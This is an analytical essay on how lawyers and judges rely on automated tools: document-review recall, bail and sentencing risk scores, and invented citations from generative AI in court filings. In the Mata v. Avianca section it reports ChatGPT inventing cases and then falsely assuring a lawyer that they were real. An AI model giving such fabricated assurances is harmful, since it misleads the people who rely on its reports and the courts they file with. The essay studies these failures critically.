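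Lawyers can measure how well document-review software works because they have a fixed set of documents, can label a sample of them, and work under a legal standard that tolerates some errors. None of these conditions holds for a brief written by generative AI.

Every relevant document that the software missed is among those it discarded, so a lawyer can estimate how many it missed by checking a random sample of the discards. The arguments and authorities that a brief leaves out are not gathered in any such collection. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that a lawyer can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. He also says that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document. That is true of a single brief, but a researcher could still test the tool that wrote it by collecting 500 of its briefs and counting how many misquote a source. A lawyer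 could not learn from that rate whether her own brief misquotes one, whereas a sample of discarded documents comes from the review she has to defend.

A reviewer can usually label an email as relevant or not in seconds. Cormack's team averaged 22 seconds per document in the slower phase of its work. At that rate, one lawyer could label a sample of 2,000 in about 12 hours. Judging whether a brief's argument is sound may take hours, and good lawyers may still disagree. Checking that the cited cases exist is quicker but catches only some of the possible errors.

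The law also expects a document search to be reasonable, not perfect. Under Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, and other rules limit the search to what is proportionate to the case. A party that finds 96% of the relevant documents has probably done enough. By contrast, a court may sanction a lawyer for one invented case in a brief that cites 25, even though the other 96% of her citations are real.

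### Disputes over labels and recall

One objection to these measurements is that recall depends on who decides which documents are relevant. In a study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot that Grossman and Cormack reanalysed, two teams of professional reviewers labelled the same 5,000 documents. Both teams chose only 28% of the documents that at least one team considered relevant. The first team's recall was 77% when a senior lawyer settled the disagreements, but 49% when measured against the documents that the company had originally produced. The second team's figures were 84% and 53%. The second team did better by both standards, so a comparison between two reviews can remain valid even when nobody agrees on the true level of recall.

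The parties can also disagree about how much recall is enough. In the worked example, finding the last 400 or so relevant documents would mean reading the other 78,000 discarded documents, or nearly 200 for each relevant one. A court would probably consider that disproportionate. But every relevant document has equal weight in the recall figure, and the missing 400 could include one that would have decided the case.

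Courts can make these disputes easier to settle by letting both sides see a labelled sample. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a 2025 case over sexual assaults on passengers, in which a California court let Uber review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity. Uber could see which items the plaintiffs' lawyers had labelled relevant and negotiate over any it disputed. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* had no such sample, so they could not contest LinkedIn's labels or estimate its recall.

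## Risk scores shown to judges before trial and at sentencing

A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. American judges see these scores mainly at the first hearing after an arrest, when they decide whether to release the defendant until trial, and again at sentencing. A lawyer can check what her software missed by reading a sample of the documents it discarded, but a judge who jails someone because of a risk score has no similar check, because nobody will see how he would have behaved if she had released him.

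### Building a score and showing it to a judge

The Public Safety Assessment is a points system that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Court staff look up nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, and add up the points for each. Race and gender are not among the nine. The totals produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges' decisions, reports that the developers appear to have derived the points from a regression on past cases and rounded them to whole numbers.

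A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, based partly on the charges and how much risk the county will tolerate. The recommendation therefore depends on a policy choice as well as a prediction. A judge could think the predictions are accurate and still reject the recommendation because she would tolerate more risk than the county does.

The private company Equivant, formerly Northpointe, makes COMPAS, which Wisconsin courts have used at sentencing. Equivant publishes little about how it calculates the scores, but researchers who tried to reconstruct them think they are roughly weighted sums. COMPAS can draw on 136 facts about a defendant. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, cite research in which a tool using only two facts predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did.

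Judges see different information in different places. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff printed out the PSA scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. In Virginia, the cover sheet of the sentencing papers had a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which an official ticked if the score was low enough. A judge who wanted the score itself had to look through the worksheets, which gave it only as a number of points. As in most places, according to Stevenson and Doleac, the papers did not show how many people with that number of points went on to reoffend. These judges therefore lacked the information about a system's past performance that Lee and See had recommended designers show users.

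### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually measure a score's predictive power by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who was later rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who was not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. For tools used at sentencing, studies of more than 500 people gave values from 0.57 to 0.75.

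The scores therefore rank defendants better than chance, but a judge also needs to know how often a warning proves correct. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime before trial, which is about the rate in Dane County. A tool that correctly flags 30 of them and wrongly flags 15% of the other defendants has an AUC of about 0.68, which is typical of these tools. Yet only 30 of the 171 people it flags, or about 18%, would commit a violent crime. A judge who sees the flag may well overestimate the risk. She would find little research to correct that impression, because few studies report how predicted risks compare with what defendants actually did.

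The outcomes are also imperfect measures of crime. Many crimes are never reported, and the number of arrests in an area depends partly on how heavily the police patrol it. Missed court dates are a more reliable test because the court records them itself.

### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first field experiment to randomise whether a judge saw a modern risk score, which took place in Dane County. Court staff gave the judge the PSA printout if the case number ended in an even digit and withheld it if the last digit was odd. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers could add information, such as whether the defendant had a job or family nearby. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which means release on a written promise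 to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release.

The trial ran from 2017 to 2019, but the published analyses cover only 1,891 cases from its first year. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how many decisions matched the recommendations. The percentages in the table are calculated from those counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
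|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Defendants given a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 70% of the time even when they had not seen it. When they received the printout, the rate was 5.6 percentage points higher, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Most of the agreement was therefore not reliance, for the reason given in the earlier example of the caseworker and the program. The 70% figure is for the control group, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report it as the rate at which judges who received the PSA followed it.

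The printout did not make the judge noticeably harsher or more lenient overall. The groups with and without the printout each had 705 signature bonds. But with the printout, the judge required cash bail more often from defendants for whom the PSA recommended it, and less often from the others.

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. One was requiring cash bail from a defendant who would have returned to court and committed no new crime on a signature bond. The other was giving a signature bond to a defendant who then missed court or committed a new crime. Seeing the printout did not significantly change how often the judge made either error. Always following the PSA's recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail, because the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge required it in only 25%. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source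 language model, and it too was harsher than the judge and made more errors.

These are interim results from a single county. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which reuses the data, adds that the earlier analysis covered only one judge. Another judge might have paid more attention to the printout or ignored it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The court's records do not show what a defendant would have done if the judge had not required cash bail, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could not count the errors directly from those records. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decisions they are evaluating determine which outcomes they can see.

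A judge may jail a defendant because of something the risk score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. Assuming that the defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same score would then make the judge's decision look like a mistake.

Randomisation is a better solution. Because the printouts went to a random half of the cases, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers do not need to know that share. If the judge gave signature bonds to more of these people in one group, fewer of them in that group faced needless cash bail.

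In Imai and colleagues' study, 52.4% of all defendants received a signature bond and committed no new crime when judges did not have the printout. With the printout, the figure was 53.1%, so needless cash bail fell by 0.7 points. The share who received a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, errors fell by 1.7 points. By the same calculation, errors for missed court dates rose by 0.8 points.

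Neither result is distinguishable from zero, because such a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the defendants' characteristics, which should narrow the margin, and they call their estimates relatively precise. The trial is good evidence that the PSA did not transform this judge's decisions, but even with the adjustment it could easily have missed a modest benefit. If the printout changed 5.6% of the decisions and the change was right 70% of the time, errors would have fallen by only 2.2 points.

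Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, dealt with selective labels by using differences in how lenient judges were. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants while a stricter colleague releases 70. The records of the extra 15 show roughly how some of the people the stricter judge jailed would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

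In a simulation of pretrial release decisions, a machine-learning model making the decisions instead of judges could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people charged with minor offences.

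The simulation shows what a good model could achieve if judges followed it. In practice judges decide for themselves, so the benefit depends on which recommendations they reject.

### Who was spared in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk score to identify them. The commission introduced the score statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. The guidelines allowed either the usual sentence or an alternative to jail or prison, so a judge did not have to give written reasons for ignoring a recommendation to divert someone.

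Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders whose risk scores fell just below the cut-off with offenders just above it. The two groups were almost alike, except that only those below the cut-off had the tick recommending diversion. Those offenders were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The tick therefore influenced judges, though fewer than half of the people who received one were diverted.

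Introducing risk scores at sentencing did not reduce total incarceration. Offenders with low scores served less time and those with high scores served more, so the effects cancelled out. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes another study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which the recommendation increased a low-risk offender's chance of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. These figures are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's result because they cover only low-risk offenders.

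Young offenders tend to reoffend more, so youth adds points to the risk score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. Adopting the score raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the increase would have been 15 percentage points.

The judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities in sentencing across the state, but the disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence.

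The score's influence declined over the years. Stevenson and Doleac take this to mean that judges did not find the score useful. Judges may also have learned which offenders usually got the tick, in which case the tick no longer gave them new information.

### Why judges depart from the recommendation

The Dane County judge's departures from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) were mostly not disuse, because following it every time would have produced more errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when to show the PSA, and the one they found would have cut errors about new crimes by only 1 point.

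*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides better evidence of disuse, from another city. It studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. Algorithm aversion might explain some of this, but the study observed the judges' decisions, not their attitudes.

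The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seem to have made good use of information it did not have. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced violent charges. The less successful judges also used information from outside the score, but they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not particularly predictive of misconduct. The study covered just 62 judges, so this account of the successful ones rests on about six people. A court that wanted to leave overrides to such judges would also need a long record of each judge's decisions to identify them.

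Judges may also have aims that the score does not measure. Virginia's judges could accept that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think him less blameworthy than a man of 40. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research therefore overestimated how often judges predict wrongly. This defence of judges is weaker for their own results on race, since no legitimate aim of sentencing justifies treating black and white defendants with the same risk differently.

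Which decisions count as better also depends on one's aims. Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated their comparison with different weights for the two kinds of error. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better than the PSA alone would have if needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that ended in a missed date. For violent crime, the judge did better even if needless cash bail was counted as only 0.35 times as bad as a release that ended in a violent crime. The PSA did not clearly do better at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

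Fear of blame is the remaining explanation. In interviews, judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who then commits a crime has worse consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have committed one. A low score gives a lenient judge some protection, because she can point to it if the person she releases commits a crime. In Virginia, sex offenders' sentences became shorter overall after courts adopted a separate score for them, even though that score only authorised longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores made judges feel safer about being lenient, but they did not test this directly.

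Two studies of bail support the idea that blame affects how judges use recommendations. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

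These judges relied on the algorithm more as election day approached and less once it had passed because a bad release could hurt them more before the election. Their trust in the algorithm probably did not rise and fall in the same way. This fits Lee and See's view that trust guides reliance without determining it, but it means that better information about a score's accuracy would correct only some of what judges do. It might help a judge who overrides the score at random, but it would do little for one who is worried about losing her seat, and it should not change the mind of one who thinks that young people deserve a second chance.

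### How far the evidence rules out over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They point to the null result in Dane County, the frequent overrides in all three places, and the fading influence of Virginia's score. If judges had grown complacent as they used the scores, their reliance should have increased.

Some laboratory studies have found that an algorithm's advice has modest effects on people's predictions. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm itself. The advice also affected predictions about high-risk black and white defendants differently. Participants in such studies read a short,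 tidy description of each defendant. A judge also hears from lawyers and sees the defendant, so she has more reasons, good and bad, to disagree with a score.

The Dane County trial supports the review's conclusion better than the review's own argument does. If the judge had deferred to the PSA, the judge would have required cash bail from about 35% of defendants in cases where the PSA was provided. The actual figure was 26%, almost the same as in cases without it. This is strong evidence that this judge, at least, did not defer wholesale to the PSA.

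Frequent overrides are weak evidence that judges don't rely too much on risk scores. A judge can reject a third of the recommendations and still rely too much on the rest, if the ones she rejects are sound and some of the ones she accepts are not. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied seem to have overridden recommendations almost at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond, and found no clear sign that seeing the advice helped the judge override it correctly.

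The averages could also hide influence on a minority of cases. Albright found a large effect, but only in cases where the judge could have decided either way. In Virginia, some courts responded more than others. The Dane County analyses covered only bail, not other conditions of release such as drug testing and electronic monitoring. If the judge compromised with wrong advice, as Agudo's mock judges often did, the effect might appear only in those other conditions.

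The review's conclusion is therefore sound if it means that judges do not defer completely to these scores. The evidence does not show that judges rely on the scores appropriately. It also shows little about other kinds of legal AI, because a risk score is simple advice on a question about which experienced judges already have opinions.

### Warnings after *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin's Supreme Court tried to keep judges from relying too heavily on risk scores by warning them. The case involved Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS scores in his sentencing report rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when refusing probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

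In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had other reasons for it. Stevenson and Doleac cite the case as an example of how little courts have restricted such tools. But the court did say that judges must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must explain the other factors that support a sentence. It also required any report containing COMPAS scores to warn the judge of several limitations:

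- The company does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on data about groups, so they can identify a high-risk group but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.
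- The developers designed COMPAS to help prison and probation officials make decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

In Lee and See's terms, most of these warnings concern process and purpose. They give a judge reasons to trust the score less, but no way to work out how much less. Suppose 60% of the people rated high risk in one county reoffend, but only 25% in another. The same warning would appear in both counties, and a judge who halved her trust in response might be too sceptical in the first and still too trusting in the second.

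The warning about race is particularly hard to apply, because a score can be equally reliable for two groups in one sense and not in another. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group would reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool identifies 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it labels high risk in each group do reoffend, so the label is equally accurate for both. But among people who would not reoffend, the tool wrongly labels 40% of the first group (200 of 500) as high risk and only 10% of the second (80 of 800). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that when groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can satisfy every standard of fairness. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" cannot tell which of these problems she faces or what adjustment to make.

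Explaining such errors to Skitka's students helped them, but they had gauges to check the advice against. A judge cannot recalculate a COMPAS score, but she can at least check the inputs to a PSA printout against the defendant's record. A county that tracked released defendants could also add to the printout the share at each score who missed court or were rearrested. That figure would leave out defendants whom judges had jailed, so it would be least reliable for the highest scores, where judges release the fewest people.

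The duty to explain other factors may do more than the warnings, because the judge must give reasons that a higher court can examine. But the duty is easy to satisfy, because almost any defendant with a high score has a criminal record, which the judge can cite as an independent reason for the sentence even though it is also one of the main reasons for the score.

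## Invented citations signed by lawyers and judges

A lawyer can usually check within a minute whether a case exists, whereas a judge cannot recalculate a COMPAS score. Yet since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have cited invented cases in courts around the world, and judges' staff have put invented quotations into court orders.

The invented citations come from generative AI tools, whose large language models generate words that are likely to follow the words before them. A citation has a fixed form, with names, a volume, a page, a court and a year, so a model can easily generate a convincing one for a case that never happened. Lawyers call these inventions hallucinations. Some legal research tools search a database of real judgments before answering, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

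### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, saying he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel describes what Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca did next.

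Schwartz normally practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT for the first time, assuming it was a "super search engine". He told it to argue for the conclusion he wanted, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts but no full judgments. Schwartz confirmed that two of the cases existed. He also looked for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, possibly before filing the brief, and could not find it.

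Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so LoDuca signed the brief on 1 March 2023. He checked its style but read none of the cases it cited, because he trusted the work of Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz later testified that he had thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get, and that he "just never thought it could be made up."

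In April the court, which had also searched for the cases, ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz gathered excerpts, and LoDuca swore to an affidavit, written by Schwartz, admitting that one case could not be found. The *Varghese* excerpt began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called the excerpt's legal analysis "gibberish".

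Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. According to its answers, the cases were real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main American legal databases. In May, Schwartz told the court that these answers had falsely reassured him. In June, he said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, and that the answers had confirmed his growing suspicions. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith.

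No matter when Schwartz asked, the model's answers were nearly useless as a check. A check helps only if its result is likely to be different when the case is fake, and a model that can invent a plausible case can just as easily invent a plausible assurance that the case is real. A lawyer in a later trademark case put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. The court found that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

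Lee and See's account of trust by analogy fits Schwartz's early decisions well. Search engines can miss cases but do not invent them, so someone who thinks ChatGPT is a search engine can assume that a case he cannot find exists and that his search missed it. Knowing how ChatGPT fails might have helped Schwartz more than knowing how often it fails. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, but 25 years of Schwartz's work gave him no information about ChatGPT.

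Over-trust is a less convincing explanation for the affidavit. By then Schwartz knew that neither his opponents nor the court could find the cases, and Castel concluded that Schwartz had consciously avoided confirming that they were fake. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered the lawyers to write to every judge falsely named as an author of the invented opinions.

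### A written policy in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*

The lawyers in *Mata* were using an unfamiliar tool that few lawyers understood. Three years later, invented cases appeared in a brief by a lawyer whose firm had a written policy against relying on unchecked output. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned all four lawyers in a dispute over legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock had found six invented citations across three documents. The city's side had submitted four of the citations and the plaintiff's side two. The other side had questioned the citations in *Mata*, but in *Withers* the court found them itself, and neither side seems to have noticed the other's.

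Kathryn Williams, the city's lead lawyer, was a partner in a Texas firm that had recently acquired research software. The firm required its lawyers to verify the software's output independently, and most of the training courses she attended in 2025 covered AI. She told Aycock that the software was built for the places where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock questioned this choice, she said that the software was supposed to cover the whole region. Aycock found that Williams had known about the limitation and acted in bad faith. Reliability on Texas law would have been little reason to trust the software on Mississippi law, so her reliance lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity.

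The policy required a check, but Aycock's order mentions nothing in the firm's procedures that would have shown whether it was done. Kathryn Williams also stressed that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were not. Aycock dismissed this as a "stroke of pure luck", quoting another judge. But it may help explain the lapse, because a lawyer who is sure of the law may see a citation as a formality and not be very curious about what the case says.

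Kathleen Wilson, the plaintiff's lead lawyer, worked alone and had no policy. She had used an AI drafting program called First Drafts for about six months. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. In March 2026, two months after apologising at the hearing, Wilson filed two documents containing invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

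Each side also had a Mississippi lawyer whose signature was on the documents. One discussed the drafts with Wilson but did not check the citations. The other had let Kathryn Williams add his signature to earlier filings that he had not read. Neither knew that the lead lawyer was using AI. In practice, both had left the checking to the person whose work they were supposed to check, unlike the second person in Skitka's simulator, who was at least supposed to watch the instruments.

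Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each, and barred Williams and Wilson from appearing in the district for two years. Their clients had 60 days to find new lawyers.

### Court orders withdrawn in Mississippi and New Jersey

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Both judges later admitted that their staff had used generative AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants.

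In Mississippi, a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, which the court issued on 20 July and replaced three days later. On 1 August, Judge Henry Wingate called the errors in the original order "clerical". He disclosed the use of AI in October, after questions from Senator Charles Grassley. In his letter, Wingate (2025) wrote that the court had mistakenly published an early draft that had not gone through his chambers' usual review.

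Neals (2025), the judge in New Jersey, gave much the same explanation for an opinion in a securities case. A law student interning for him had used ChatGPT for research, against the policies of the judge's chambers and the student's law school. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reports that the opinion contained quotations that did not exist in the cases it cited. The opinion remained on the public docket for about three weeks before a defence lawyer wrote to the court about it.

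If both accounts are complete, nobody carried out the usual reviews, so the letters give no evidence of how many invented quotations those reviews would catch. Neither judge says whether he had read the draft before the court published it. In *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, the senator argues that blaming a clerk or an intern should not excuse a judge, because blaming a junior colleague would not excuse a lawyer.

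Judge Neals, who had banned generative AI by word of mouth, put the ban in writing. Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. *Withers* shows that a written rule can achieve little on its own. Attaching the cases is probably stronger protection than a written ban, because it leaves evidence that someone looked for each case.

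These chambers are probably not unusual in using AI. Williams's *From Process to Evidence* cites a survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). Williams gives an undated figure of over 2,293, which is probably a later count. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, a separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

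Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in the whole of 2025. It also describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. People without lawyers were responsible for 60% of the American cases.

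A filing enters the database only if someone notices the error, a court mentions it in a decision and Charlotin hears of it. Charlotin says that he does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court, and that he includes some cases where AI use was only alleged. His list shows that the problem is widespread and continued long after *Mata* became famous. It cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows the total number of AI-assisted filings.

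Recorded cases of invented citations can increase while the rate per AI-assisted filing falls. Suppose lawyers and litigants submit 20,000 filings written with AI in one year, and courts record inventions in 500 of them. If the next year there are 60,000 such filings and 1,100 recorded cases, the rate has fallen from 2.5% to 1.8%. Something like this may be happening, because lawyers and litigants are using AI more. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and complaints are only one kind of filing, but use has clearly grown a great deal. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more alert to invented cases, which would raise the count even if the filings were no worse.

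The tools' error rates also can't be compared without knowing how much each tool is used. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that most decisions did not identify the tool. Those that did named ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, as well as the AI products of Westlaw and LexisNexis and the proofreading program Grammarly. A tool could be named most often because it errs often or because more people use it.

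The breakdown by type of error is probably skewed as well. A judge discovers an invented case as soon as she fails to find it, but she has to read a real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it. Misdescriptions may therefore make up a larger share of all errors than of the errors that courts record.

### Measured error rates

The best-known measurements are of older systems. Dahl and colleagues asked general chatbots available in 2023 about case law, and 58% to 82% of the answers were wrong. Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools available in 2024, which gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites that range as evidence that tools with access to a legal database hallucinate.

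Neither range measures how often citations are invented, because the researchers scored whole answers. An answer can also be wrong because it misstates the law or cites a real case that does not support its claim. Both studies tested tools that their makers have since changed or replaced, so the figures could greatly overstate the error rates of the best current systems.

According to Williams, the New York State Bar Association acknowledged in its 2026 ethics guidance that independent studies and benchmarks were not available. He adds that existing studies do not measure how serious the errors are or how easily a reader would notice them. A lawyer deciding how much to trust a current tool would therefore have to rely mostly on her own experience with it, which can easily mislead her.

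### Why a careful person misses them

Even a low rate of invented citations can cause trouble because a brief cites many cases. If each citation independently has a 2% chance of being invented, a brief with 20 citations has a 33% chance of containing at least one invented citation. If the lawyer checks the citations and catches 95% of the invented ones, the chance that at least one remains falls to 2%.

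If each brief has a 2% chance of containing an invented case, a firm that files 100 briefs a year has an 86% chance of filing at least one invented case. Invented cases tend to cluster, as they did in *Mata*, because a tool that lacks the relevant cases may invent several. With clustering, fewer briefs would contain invented cases than this calculation suggests, but each of those briefs would contain more of them.

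Experience is a poor guide to how often a research tool invents citations. If the rate is 2%, a lawyer who checks all 20 citations in her first brief has a 67% chance of finding nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 2%, she would need about 150 correct citations in a row, and most people would probably stop checking much sooner. Parasuraman's participants also caught fewer faults when the automation's reliability was constant, which is similar to what a lawyer experiences with a tool that is nearly always right.

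Fluent writing makes invented cases harder to spot. When a junior colleague has not understood a case, her summary is often vague or awkward, and a supervisor learns to check such passages more closely. A language model can describe an invented case in the same confident prose it uses for a real one. The *Varghese* excerpt was incoherent to anyone who read it carefully, but it had a docket number, a named panel of judges and citations to other cases. A lawyer with a deadline that afternoon is likely to notice those features before the incoherence.

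Some errors also take longer to find than others. Looking up an invented case takes about a minute. A lawyer has to open the judgment and search for the words to find a false quotation, and has to read at least part of it to decide whether the case supports the argument. In LawDistrict's sample, a lawyer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed nearly half of the errors. Even a search by name can now mislead a hurried reader, because real judgments about sanctions mention the invented case *Varghese*.

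### Automatic citation checkers

Williams considers citation checking a well-defined task with adequate tools. Software can establish whether a case exists by looking up its citation in a complete database, but it is harder for software to judge whether the case supports the sentence that cites it.

Even a checker that looks only for invented cases could give mostly false warnings if its database is incomplete and invented citations are rare, as in the earlier example of forged signatures. Suppose it catches 85% of invented citations and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. Among 1,000 citations, 20 of them invented, it would flag about 17 invented citations and 98 real ones. Roughly six in seven warnings would be false, and the checker would miss three invented citations.

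This is still useful if the lawyer investigates every warning, because she has 115 citations to examine instead of 1,000. But she may start to dismiss the warnings, like the clerk in that example. She may also stop checking the 885 citations that the software passed, including the three invented ones.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj argued in "The Verification-Value Paradox" (2025) that the net value of AI to lawyers will often be negligible. A lawyer has a strict duty not to mislead the court, and she cannot tell from a model's output which parts are true, so she has to check all of it by hand. The more work she gives the model, the more she has to check.

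The argument is strongest when checking the work means repeating it, such as searching for precedents that a brief leaves out, and weaker when the lawyer would have had to read the same cases anyway. The hypothetical figures below are for a brief that cites 20 cases, each taking 15 minutes to read and one minute to look up.

| Method | Research and writing | Separate checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
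| Without AI | 12 hours, including reading the cases | None | 12 hours |
| With AI, reading every case | 3 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| With AI, confirming only that each case exists | 3 hours | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |

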